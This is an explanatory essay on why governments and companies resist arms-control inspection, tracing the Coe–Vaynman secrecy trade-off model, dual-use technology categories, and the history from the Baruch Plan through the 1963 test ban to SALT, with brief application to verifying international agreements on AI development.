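# Why states and companies resist inspection: arms control, chemicals, climate reporting and AI

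## What inspection reveals and why it is refused

Parties to an agreement on weapons, chemicals or emissions usually want to know whether the others are keeping it. Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on that question. For example, one government counts another's missile silos on satellite photographs and compares the number with the limit in a treaty. Being inspected has a drawback, because a visitor who comes to look for one thing also sees whatever is next to it. Governments and companies have resisted inspection for this and several other reasons since the first proposals for international control of atomic energy in 1946. They now also disagree over inspecting the data centers where companies train artificial intelligence (AI).

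An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where the regulated activity happens, as when staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency enter a nuclear power plant. States can instead check compliance with a treaty from outside, without anyone's permission, using their own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the US-Soviet agreements of the early 1970s relied on these means after Soviet objections to on-site inspection had held up earlier efforts.

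Inspections also differ in what triggers them. A routine inspection is a scheduled or quota-based visit to a declared site, and it implies no accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons, inspectors regularly visit declared military and industrial sites to check what governments have reported, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit requested by a party that suspects a violation at a particular site. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the team can arrive in the country as little as 12 hours after the government learns the location.

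Confidential business information means trade secrets and other commercial data whose disclosure would help competitors, such as the temperature and catalyst that give a chemical plant its high yield. AI companies guard their models' weights and training code most closely. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a rival that copied a chatbot's weights could run it without paying to train it. Training code is the software and settings that turn data and computing power into a model, such as the program that sets the order of the data and how strongly each batch changes the weights.

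### Four grounds for refusal, and a fifth possibility

In arms negotiations, the most common reason for refusing inspection is to protect military secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1951 US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate about a proposed census of both superpowers' forces. The CIA found that frequent, thorough and unrestricted inspection would make it hardest for the Soviet Union to hide anything but would also expose the most American secrets, so it advised limiting the inspections.

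Companies worry that inspections will expose trade secrets, and their governments take up that concern. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for the treaty on biological weapons for this reason. With AI, commercial and military reasons for refusing inspection are hard to separate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the risk that inspectors who certify how much computing power a data center holds could also learn what security systems guard it and where its hardware is vulnerable. Competitors and hostile intelligence services could both use that knowledge.

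A government may also object to the inspector's standing, whatever the inspector would see. It may argue that states are sovereign equals, so no outsider may judge it, or at least not single it out. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* records that when Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit United Nations inspectors, it demanded respect for its dignity, sovereignty and territorial integrity, and wanted the UN to apply the same disarmament rules to Israel. Making the inspectors more discreet would not have met those demands.

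A country's constitution may protect private property or forbid searches without a warrant, so its government cannot simply promise foreign inspectors entry to a privately owned factory. The chemical treaty therefore requires a state under challenge to allow the greatest access it can, taking into account any constitutional duties on property rights and on searches and seizures. The state may also take measures to protect national security.

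Any of these objections can also be a cover for a violation. The chemical treaty therefore forbids a government to use the treaty's protections to hide a breach. A government that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. This duty is part of managed access, the rules under which the inspected side may shroud or restrict what inspectors see as long as it still shows compliance.

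It is hard to tell from a refusal alone whether a state is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation, since honest and cheating states can give the same reasons. An offer of a substitute that would settle the suspicion is better evidence of good faith, as is a change of position once the stated danger is gone. If a government objects that inspectors would see its radar, but also rejects an inspection with the radar covered, the radar was probably not the reason. Internal records are the best evidence because they show what officials told one another, but they tend to come out decades later or after a regime has fallen. The pattern of refusals across sites helps only where secrets and possible violations are in different places.

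Iraq shows how badly such inferences can go wrong. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove mentions of nerve agents. Powell took it as proof of obstruction. A later Pentagon study, summarized in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that this was a mistake and that the Iraqis were clearing away lingering traces while trying to cooperate. In its own review, Time reported, the CIA essentially admitted that its analysts had assumed Saddam Hussein was lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. The assumption was wrong, though not foolish, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons program for years after the 1991 Gulf War.

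### A model of the trade-off

Arming is expensive (about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016), and rivals in an arms race could often reach the same result by bargaining and keep the money. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, argue that rivals arm anyway because the inspections that could dispel fears of cheating would also reveal too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect it.

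In their model, state B could arm and state A could monitor it. The two divide a disputed prize, worth 1 in each round, over infinitely many rounds. In each round, A can either offer B a share of the prize or end the game with a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then chooses whether to invest in arms. The investment costs B something and succeeds with a certain probability, and everyone can see if it succeeds. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B is open than if A has only its own satellites and spies.

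The theory turns on one further assumption. Opening up may improve A's prospects in a fight, because inspectors can recruit sources or note where to aim. A deal under inspection therefore has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. In slightly simplified notation:

Transparency: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W<sub>B</sub> − V) − k

Security: 1 + δW<sub>A</sub>(τ) − k + δ[λW<sub>B</sub> + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

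τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt to arm, k is the cost of the attempt and λ is its chance of success. The discount factor δ is the weight each side gives to the next round. W<sub>B</sub> is what conflict is worth to B once it has armed, and W<sub>A</sub>(τ) is what conflict is worth to A when B is open to degree τ. V is what B can expect if the deal collapses, and S is the waste that the deal saves. Under the transparency line, B must stand to lose more from detection than it could gain by arming in secret. Under the security line, some division of the prize must still satisfy both A, who could exploit what it has learned, and B, who could shut out inspectors and arm. The first requirement sets a minimum for τ and the second sets a maximum. Where outside monitoring is not enough on its own, a deal exists if and only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

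As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that the whole stream of prizes is worth 10. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. Conflict is worth 6 to B if it is armed and 2 if it is not, and it is worth 5 to A while B stays closed. Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm and A tolerates it. B's expected payoff is then about 2.3 and A's about 7.2, and the remaining 0.5 is wasted. With these numbers, the two conditions require that the chance of detection be at least 0.43 and that conflict be worth no more than about 7.4 to A.

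Suppose satellites alone would have a 0.2 chance of catching B, too low for a deal. If the weapons come from one factory far from any other secret, inspectors learn little of use in war, and A's value from conflict might reach 7.4 only when the chance of detection is 0.8. Any inspection regime with a detection chance between 0.43 and 0.8 would then work. If the weapons instead sit on bases among air defenses and command posts, every visit helps A plan an attack, and A's value from conflict might reach 7.4 when the chance of detection is just 0.25. Because a deal needs at least 0.43, no inspection regime can catch enough and still be safe for B, and the two sides keep wasting money that a deal would have saved.

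If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the model would always allow a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Without a deal, B stays closed even though A knows that B is arming, a point Coe and Vaynman develop in their online appendix. Since B's secrecy protects its position in a fight and hides no arming that A hasn't already assumed, secrecy by itself is poor evidence of a hidden breach.

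The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what is near the thing being limited. Coe and Vaynman cite the nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, which gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Under the model, excluding the bases, which critics called a loophole, may have been necessary for any deal, because access to them would also have given Washington a list of targets.

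### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers agreed in Washington and London to limit large warships. They did so without inspections because a battleship took years to build and nobody could hide one. The British Admiralty thought investigation of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary." Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, since conscripts and airliners could be quickly converted to military use. France wanted inspectors, but Britain refused them. British cabinet papers show that stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it once inspectors had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn of the defenses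 of the Philippines. The powers reached no agreement on land or air forces.

In Iraq, inspections risked exposing information that could endanger Saddam Hussein. The United States was backing coups and uprisings against him while UN inspectors searched for weapons, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide a weapons program, and Saddam lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, and on captured audiotapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. By then Iraq had none, though it meant to resume its programs once sanctions ended.

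This is strong evidence that the Iraqis believed they faced the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it alone prevented a deal. Saddam and his advisers also came to believe that no amount of compliance would get the sanctions lifted, which would have given them a reason to stop cooperating even if inspectors leaked nothing.

For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with the SALT I agreements of 1972. By 1972 satellites could count launchers from orbit, so the United States could drop its demand for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of mobile missiles, to the invention of inspections that revealed less. Internal Soviet records are scarce for most of the period, and the public positions of both governments are unreliable evidence of what they wanted. Some American offers of inspection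 were insincere. According to the appendix, Washington at times proposed visits it would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and lose the moral high ground.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40 percent of all arming over two centuries. This figure measures how much money was at stake in these cases, not what share of the world's arms races the trade-off caused. Three settings selected by the theory's own proponents are not enough to establish that share.

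### When civilian and military uses mix

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling something "dual-use" explains little. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) divides the idea into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily military use can be told apart from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In the earlier model, poor distinguishability raises the floor because inspectors must look harder to catch a violation. High integration lowers the ceiling because they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

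Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies along these lines. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses, kept apart | Many uses, found everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: states watch from outside or limit visits tightly |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

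Anti-satellite weapons are their main example of the bottom right corner. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon but found no acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could pose an unacceptable risk to the United States by disclosing information. Soviet diplomats had made the same argument about other weapons for decades.

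The pattern is suggestive, but the group in which agreements fail has only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe coded them themselves. The one exception, the ban on biological weapons, has no working verification. Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the same group, since military and civilian systems look alike and armies and businesses will use them everywhere. That prediction goes beyond their evidence, because their sample excludes technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and their conclusion describes AI as one of these technologies.

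How much an inspection reveals also depends partly on what inspectors look at. Vaynman and Volpe have in mind access to the inner workings of AI systems, but inspectors could also look at data centers, which are large buildings with large power supplies. Integration is also partly a choice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less.

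### What the two accounts leave out

Both accounts assume that each side would prefer a deal if it could be checked safely. Daley (2026) states this assumption openly in *Proving the Negative*, which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a US-Chinese agreement on declaring large AI training runs. If a big enough lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to accept even perfect monitoring. The historian James Cameron raises a related doubt about the Cold War in *What History Can Teach* (2020). He argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, a purpose that a two-player model leaves out.

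The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is skeptical of arms control, holds that opponents with hostile designs will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. In Coe and Vaynman's model, motives stop mattering once there is enough monitoring, because the other side sees any cheating at once and responds. The Institute disputes that the other side will respond, contending that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, raising the chance of detection deters less cheating than the model implies, because the model assumes that detected cheating is punished. This gap between detection and punishment seems real to me, and more inspection would not close it.

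Coe and Vaynman treat domestic politics only briefly. They read the quarrels between American hawks and doves as different estimates of how likely and how dangerous Soviet cheating was. Without the trade-off, they say, negotiators could simply have adopted whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious faction. This argument fits people who want more inspection better than it fits officials who want none because inspectors would embarrass them. The appendix itself reports that Soviet political leaders came to see their generals' objections as a way of hiding disorder in the ranks, which threatened careers more than the country.

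The model omits prestige for a similar reason. Its states care about their share of the prize and their prospects in a conflict, so an inspection that reveals nothing does not harm them. But a 1963 US government paper, which the appendix also cites, listed military exposure as the main Soviet concern, followed by a "fundamental objection" to any rival source of authority on Soviet soil. Shrouds and sensors do not address an objection to the inspector's authority, though equal treatment of both sides might.

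Both accounts treat the state as the only decision-maker, and companies are their largest omission. Coe and Vaynman count only losses in the military balance. Vaynman and Volpe also count losses from industrial espionage, and they note that chemical firms pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but they assume that governments put military secrets first. A firm may sensibly oppose an inspection that its government would gain by accepting, because the firm alone bears the loss of its secrets, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the security that the agreement provides. In AI, private companies own many of the leading models and much of the hardware that trains them, so a government that offers foreign inspectors access must first persuade or overrule the owners.

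## 1946 to 1963: the Soviet Union refuses inspectors

The United States proposed international inspection of atomic energy while it was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to laboratories, and send inspectors freely into every country. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was running.

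Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and then work out the controls. The veto would stay. Moscow called the Baruch Plan an attempt to secure American nuclear dominance, and Gromyko later objected that such an authority would infringe on the sovereignty of the countries it inspected by interfering in their economic life.

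Both objections had some substance. The plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs and knowledge for an unstated period while stopping everyone else. But the Soviet Union also had a secret bomb program to protect. Its first reactor started up in December 1946, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. Baruch's inspectors would have found the program, and the authority he proposed would have taken it over. A government determined to build the bomb had to refuse the plan, however discreet the inspectors were, so the refusal in 1946 is poor evidence of what Moscow thought about inspection in general.

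In June 1947 Gromyko gave some ground by proposing an international commission that would periodically inspect declared mines and atomic plants and carry out special investigations where it suspected a violation. This combined what would later be called routine inspection with a rough form of challenge inspection. Western governments thought the proposal too weak because a country could divert material between visits or build a plant it never declared, and the veto would still protect it from punishment.

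In its next offer, on May 10, 1955, the Soviet Union accepted much of an earlier British and French disarmament plan. It proposed control posts with resident foreign observers at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, rather than at atomic plants. The observers would notice an army gathering for a surprise attack but would not see bomb factories, and the Soviet Union conceded in the proposal that a government could hide nuclear weapons from any inspectorate. The United States then backed away from terms it had earlier supported and rejected the offer because it wanted wider controls.

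At the Geneva summit that July, President Dwight Eisenhower made a counteroffer that became known as Open Skies. The two countries would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that it was a plan for espionage.

The exchange offered both sides the same rights, but the Americans would have learned much more from the photographs, including where to aim their weapons. Anyone could buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, while the Soviet Union kept whole cities off its maps. The CIA was already preparing a high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, and began flying it over Soviet territory a year later without permission. Khrushchev was right that Washington wanted the pictures for its own purposes, though they might also have calmed American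 fears of a surprise attack. A US government chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group, records that in May 1956 the Western powers still demanded inspection rights, including aerial reconnaissance, from the start of any disarmament.

### The Conference of Experts

Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests turned public attention to a narrower goal, a ban on testing. In April 1958 Eisenhower suggested that technicians from both sides first work out which controls a ban would need. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July as the Conference of Experts.

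The Americans wanted 650 monitoring posts around the world and the Soviets 100 to 110. The British brokered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten at sea, which would record sound waves, ground tremors and radio signals and collect radioactive debris. After a suspicious event, a plane supplied by the inspected country would fly over the area. The experts expected this network to detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 13 kilotons.

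The conference did not settle who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit the scene of a tremor, but the Soviet government treated the matter of control as closed. In a paper circulated at the United Nations, it argued that the conference had removed any excuse about the difficulty of control, and that the real obstacle was American and British unwillingness to stop testing. In another United Nations paper, it dismissed the Western offer to suspend tests for one year, saying that preparing the next series took exactly that long.

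All three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn, and negotiations on a treaty began. Under the Soviet proposals, citizens of the host country would hold most of the jobs at each control post and make up the inspection teams, and the supervising commission could act only by unanimous vote. The West wanted half of each post's staff to come from another nuclear power and half from neutral countries. The Soviet terms would have let a government report on its own compliance and veto any inspection it disliked.

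In his April 1959 *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower proposed getting around the dispute over inspection by banning tests in the atmosphere first and continuing to negotiate about the rest. Khrushchev called this a dishonest deal, but the Soviet Union signed a very similar agreement in 1963.

### Why an earthquake can look like a bomb

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement that reaches each seismometer should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some seismometers record a push first and others a pull. When the signal is strong, a clear initial pull at several seismometers is enough to rule out a bomb.

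Small events are harder to identify. At a station a thousand kilometers away, the first movement from a small explosion may be weaker than the background tremor from wind, surf and traffic. If only a few stations record that movement clearly and all of them show a push, the source could be a bomb or an earthquake whose pulls went unrecorded. Depth helps somewhat, since nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometers down, but many earthquakes are shallow and the depth estimates of the 1950s were rough.

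New American data from underground tests in Nevada then made the experts' forecast look too optimistic. In early 1959 the United States told the Soviet delegation that the network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more and would need many more posts, some on Soviet soil. The Soviets suspected that the Americans had falsified the data. The same year, American researchers calculated that exploding a bomb inside a very large cavern would shake the surrounding rock far less, so a 300-kiloton explosion might register as one kiloton. The physicist Hans Bethe, who favored a ban, largely confirmed the theory. A third American study found that even inspectors at the site would have serious difficulty establishing that a test had taken place.

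In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, complained that someone found a new scientific theory whenever agreement came near, and feared that the hopes of mankind would be buried in the "big hole." His suspicion was understandable, but Bethe's agreement makes it hard to dismiss the cavern as an invention of people who wanted to go on testing. Hiding a test in a cavern was a real possibility, though it would have been very expensive.

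### From twenty to seven, and from three to none

Macmillan proposed in February 1959 that each side accept a fixed number of on-site inspections a year. The Soviets privately suggested three. The Americans argued that the number should depend on how many unexplained tremors occurred, and in February 1960 asked for about 20. The Soviets accepted the principle of a quota in March but insisted that the number was a political choice. Agreement seemed close until May, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed.

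In Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that more than three inspections a year would amount to espionage. Time's *Russia* quoted him saying in the same dispute, "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." He also wanted Western, Soviet and neutral representatives to run the control body jointly, each with a veto. That summer the Soviet Union resumed testing. By April 1962, Soviet negotiators were rejecting any international check on unexplained tremors inside their country, according to a joint US-British statement in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962).

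Soviet leaders were more willing to accept machines than inspectors. In September 1962, Khrushchev agreed to two or three automatic seismic stations on the territory of each nuclear power, which he called "mechanical control without men" (Khrushchev, 1962). Diplomats called them black boxes. Kennedy's advisers thought the sites the Soviets chose were unhelpful because they were outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there could help detect tremors but would do little to distinguish earthquakes from explosions.

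On December 19, 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was eight to ten, down from an earlier demand for 12 to 20. Khrushchev answered in January that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to it only for the sake of a treaty.

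By February the United States was asking for seven inspections, and neither side changed its number after that. Kennedy was willing to accept six, but his government never made this clear to the Soviets. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. In a joint letter of April 15, sent in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan noted that Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first and leave the details for later, while they wanted to know first how an inspection would work. They suggested a quota covering several years, which either side could draw on more flexibly.

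Daley observes that three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. American officials could not agree among themselves on how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

### What three or seven inspections could catch

A hypothetical example shows how much the gap mattered. Suppose the instruments record 100 ambiguous events in a year, of which 95 are earthquakes and five are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose events at random, never visit the same one twice, and always recognize a test site.

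It is easiest to start with the chance that they find nothing. The first visit goes to an earthquake with probability 95/100. If it does, 94 earthquakes remain among 99 events, so the second visit also fails with probability 94/99, and the third with probability 93/98. Multiplying the three gives 0.856, which leaves a chance of about 14 percent that at least one visit finds a test. In general, with N events, T hidden tests and k inspections:

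P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N − T, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of N, and C(N − T, k) is the number of those choices that contain only earthquakes. Seven inspections would catch a cheater in about 31 percent of years, and the 20 that the United States originally demanded would do so in about 68 percent. If inspectors could recognize a real test site only half the time, three inspections would catch a cheater in about 7 percent of years.

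Macmillan did a similar calculation for Kennedy, assuming 25 unidentified events a year and one hidden test. He put the chance that an inspection would find the test at almost one in four with seven inspections, one in five with five, and one in nine with three. For a single test, the formula reduces to the number of inspections divided by the number of unidentified events (k/N), which gives 28, 20 and 12 percent, close to his figures.

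Inspectors would have visited the most suspicious events rather than choosing at random. A tremor in a region that never has earthquakes would have been especially suspicious, which is why Kennedy objected when Khrushchev wanted to confine visits to earthquake zones. Suppose better instruments allowed the inspectors in the example to dismiss 75 of the 100 events as natural, while all five tests stayed among the remaining 25. Three visits would then have about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about an 84 percent chance. Sorting the events better would have helped more than adding four visits, and Macmillan expected the West to need fewer inspections as its instruments improved.

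But a cheater could also improve its odds by testing in an earthquake zone, keeping the explosions small, or waiting until December, when the inspectors might have used up their annual quota. Macmillan suggested dealing with the last of these by carrying unused visits over into the next year. He also thought that even a modest chance of being caught would deter Moscow, because it would be humiliated and would lose a possible agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands. The number of inspections needed therefore depended at least as much on what would deter Moscow as on the calculated odds of catching a test.

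### A treaty without inspectors

Khrushchev withdrew his offer in the spring. On July 15, 1963, he told the American envoy Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham in the Kremlin that he would not accept a single inspection. Harriman reported the exchange that followed in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Harriman said that the United States had no intention of spying, and Khrushchev compared the country to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

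All three governments then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Explosions in the air spread debris across borders, where other countries can collect it, so neither side asked for visits. The negotiators left out underground tests, the only kind for which the Americans insisted on inspectors. Khrushchev had earlier proposed pairing the partial ban with a five-year halt to underground testing. Kennedy refused in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, partly because he would not ask the Senate for a treaty that might lapse if talks on underground tests failed. He also pointed out that the tests covered by the partial ban were the ones that increased fallout.

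The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963, and it took effect in October. It substantially reduced the concentration of radioactive particles in the air, though France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did not slow the arms race, because both superpowers moved their testing underground.

The partial ban also favored the United States, which had more experience of testing underground. By 1962 it had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two, and many in the Soviet weapons industry opposed the treaty for that reason. Khrushchev accepted this disadvantage, which suggests that keeping inspectors out was more than a bargaining point for him. He also wanted better relations after the Cuban crisis, and a partial ban was the quickest way to get them.

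### Why did Moscow refuse?

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear spying. Its leaders knew why American planes were photographing Soviet territory, but it took them four years to shoot one down. Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* describes American planners of the 1950s as drawn to the idea of winning a war with a single blow, which would have required knowing where Soviet forces were.

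In July 1961 Khrushchev proposed foreign observers at railway junctions, ports and airfields, much as Moscow had in 1955, and he did so again in the conversation about the cat. Both times he excluded missile bases. He explained why in 1961 to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, according to the Soviet record of their talk, the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). Missiles were now the main Soviet weapon, he said, and nobody would see them while the United States kept bases abroad. Since Moscow was willing to admit observers to its airfields, a general dislike of foreigners probably does not explain its refusals.

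Military weakness gave Moscow another reason to keep the bases closed. Greiner notes that the Soviets worried, rightly, about their air defenses and their ability to strike back after an American attack. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Inspectors would have revealed that he was exaggerating. The missile bases fit the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model very well.

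This explanation fits test ban inspections less well. A team examining a small area around a tremor in Kamchatka would seldom come near a missile base. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the journey and some special arrangement if a tremor occurred near a sensitive site. Soviet negotiators could have listed the conditions that would make visits safe, but they declined to discuss procedures until the West had agreed on a number of visits. Macmillan also saw that once Khrushchev had accepted three visits, he could hardly argue that a fourth or a seventh would endanger the country. Khrushchev may have refused more because he regarded three as a large concession, made against the wishes of other Soviet officials. He later told his son that if you "hold out a finger to them," then "they chop off your whole hand," and he may have taken the American response as proof that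 any concession would bring further demands.

The Soviet refusal is better explained by how the country was run than by national character. A foreign inspector learns much more in a state that controls newspapers, maps and travel than in an open one, where most of what he sees is also available to a tourist. Inspections on the same terms would therefore reveal more about the closed side. Macmillan himself put much of the refusal down to an old Russian dislike of contact with outsiders, but that is a weak explanation for a position that changed at least four times in four years.

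The most developed Soviet argument was about when inspection should happen. Khrushchev told McCloy that monitoring before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence." The Americans would see what the Soviets had and might then lose interest in disarming. He wanted each stage of disarmament to include only the inspection needed to check it. Inspectors could go anywhere after complete disarmament, because there would be nothing left to spy on.

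This was a fair objection to Open Skies, which would have opened both countries to cameras without removing any weapons. It was a much weaker objection to inspecting a test ban, because both sides would stop testing at once. Accepting it would also have left a gap in any treaty that reduced forces. In September 1961 McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on a set of disarmament principles except for one American sentence, which would have let inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records that Zorin declined the sentence, which he called control over armaments. But if a country burns 100 bombers in front of inspectors, they can't tell whether it has kept its promise unless they know whether 50 or 500 remain. Verification therefore required a full count of the remaining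 weapons, as the Americans argued, though the Soviets were right that this count would also serve as a target list.

Some of the Soviet position was propaganda. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American intelligence agencies judged in April 1961 that Soviet leaders saw disarmament as a prime chance to advance their political aims, but the agencies were less sure how much those leaders wanted an agreement. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko later described Khrushchev's 1959 plan for general and complete disarmament, in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, as a propaganda success that Western leaders recognized as a ploy. Soviet weapons scientists also wanted more tests. In the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev says that they had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions for it, and that he had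 told them the Americans might help by testing first. A few weeks later the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium without waiting for the Americans.

American motives were mixed too. In 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a halt to tests could put the Russians "on the spot." An American memorandum in the ICAAD archive recommends pairing a one-year suspension with inspection proposals to "put the ball back in the Soviet court." Britain, which had not finished testing its own hydrogen bomb, pressed Washington in 1957 to attach a condition it expected Moscow to reject. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department opposed a ban for years, and demanding stricter inspection was a respectable way to do so.

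None of this shows that Eisenhower or Kennedy wanted the talks to fail. Khrushchev told McCloy he believed Eisenhower had sincerely wanted disarmament, and Kennedy cut his demand for inspections by more than half within months, despite resistance at home. Historians still disagree about Eisenhower's intentions. Kennedy never had to ask the Senate to ratify a comprehensive ban, so nobody knows whether Washington would have accepted seven inspections, or six.

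## 1963 to 1985: checking from outside, and limited inspection of civilian nuclear plants

After the 1963 treaty, which had no inspectors, the Soviet government argued that a complete test ban didn't need them either, since each country could rely on its own instruments. The Congressional Record for 1973 shows that the United States was still asking for the inspections it had wanted ten years earlier. For missiles, however, satellites had allowed it to drop its demand for inspections.

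### Limits that satellites could check

On May 26, 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements that concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty limited defenses against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side would check the other by national technical means, such as satellites. Both promised not to interfere with those means or impede them by deliberate concealment, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. For example, a government could not blind a satellite or camouflage a new silo to keep it from being counted.

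The Soviet promise not to interfere with photographic satellites was a real concession, although it let no inspectors into the country. Soviet forces had earlier shot down a U-2 for taking the same kind of pictures. The Soviet Union also had its own satellites to protect. The agreements avoided the word "satellite," partly because American officials feared that discussing space photography openly would disturb the Soviets.

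The method of checking helped determine what the two sides could limit. A missile silo is a large concrete shaft that takes months to build, whereas a warhead fits under a missile's nose cone. Dewey (1987) explains in *The Verification Issue* that the SALT agreements counted launchers because nobody could have verified the number of warheads without the on-site inspection that Moscow refused. A thousand launchers might carry a thousand warheads, or ten thousand if each missile held ten. Radio signals from test flights helped analysts estimate how much a missile could lift, but in 1987 they still did not know whether the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, carried ten warheads, fourteen or more. Another obstacle was that the United States was several years ahead in putting multiple warheads on one missile and was reluctant to give up its lead. Both countries added thousands of warheads during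 the 1970s without breaking the freeze on launchers.

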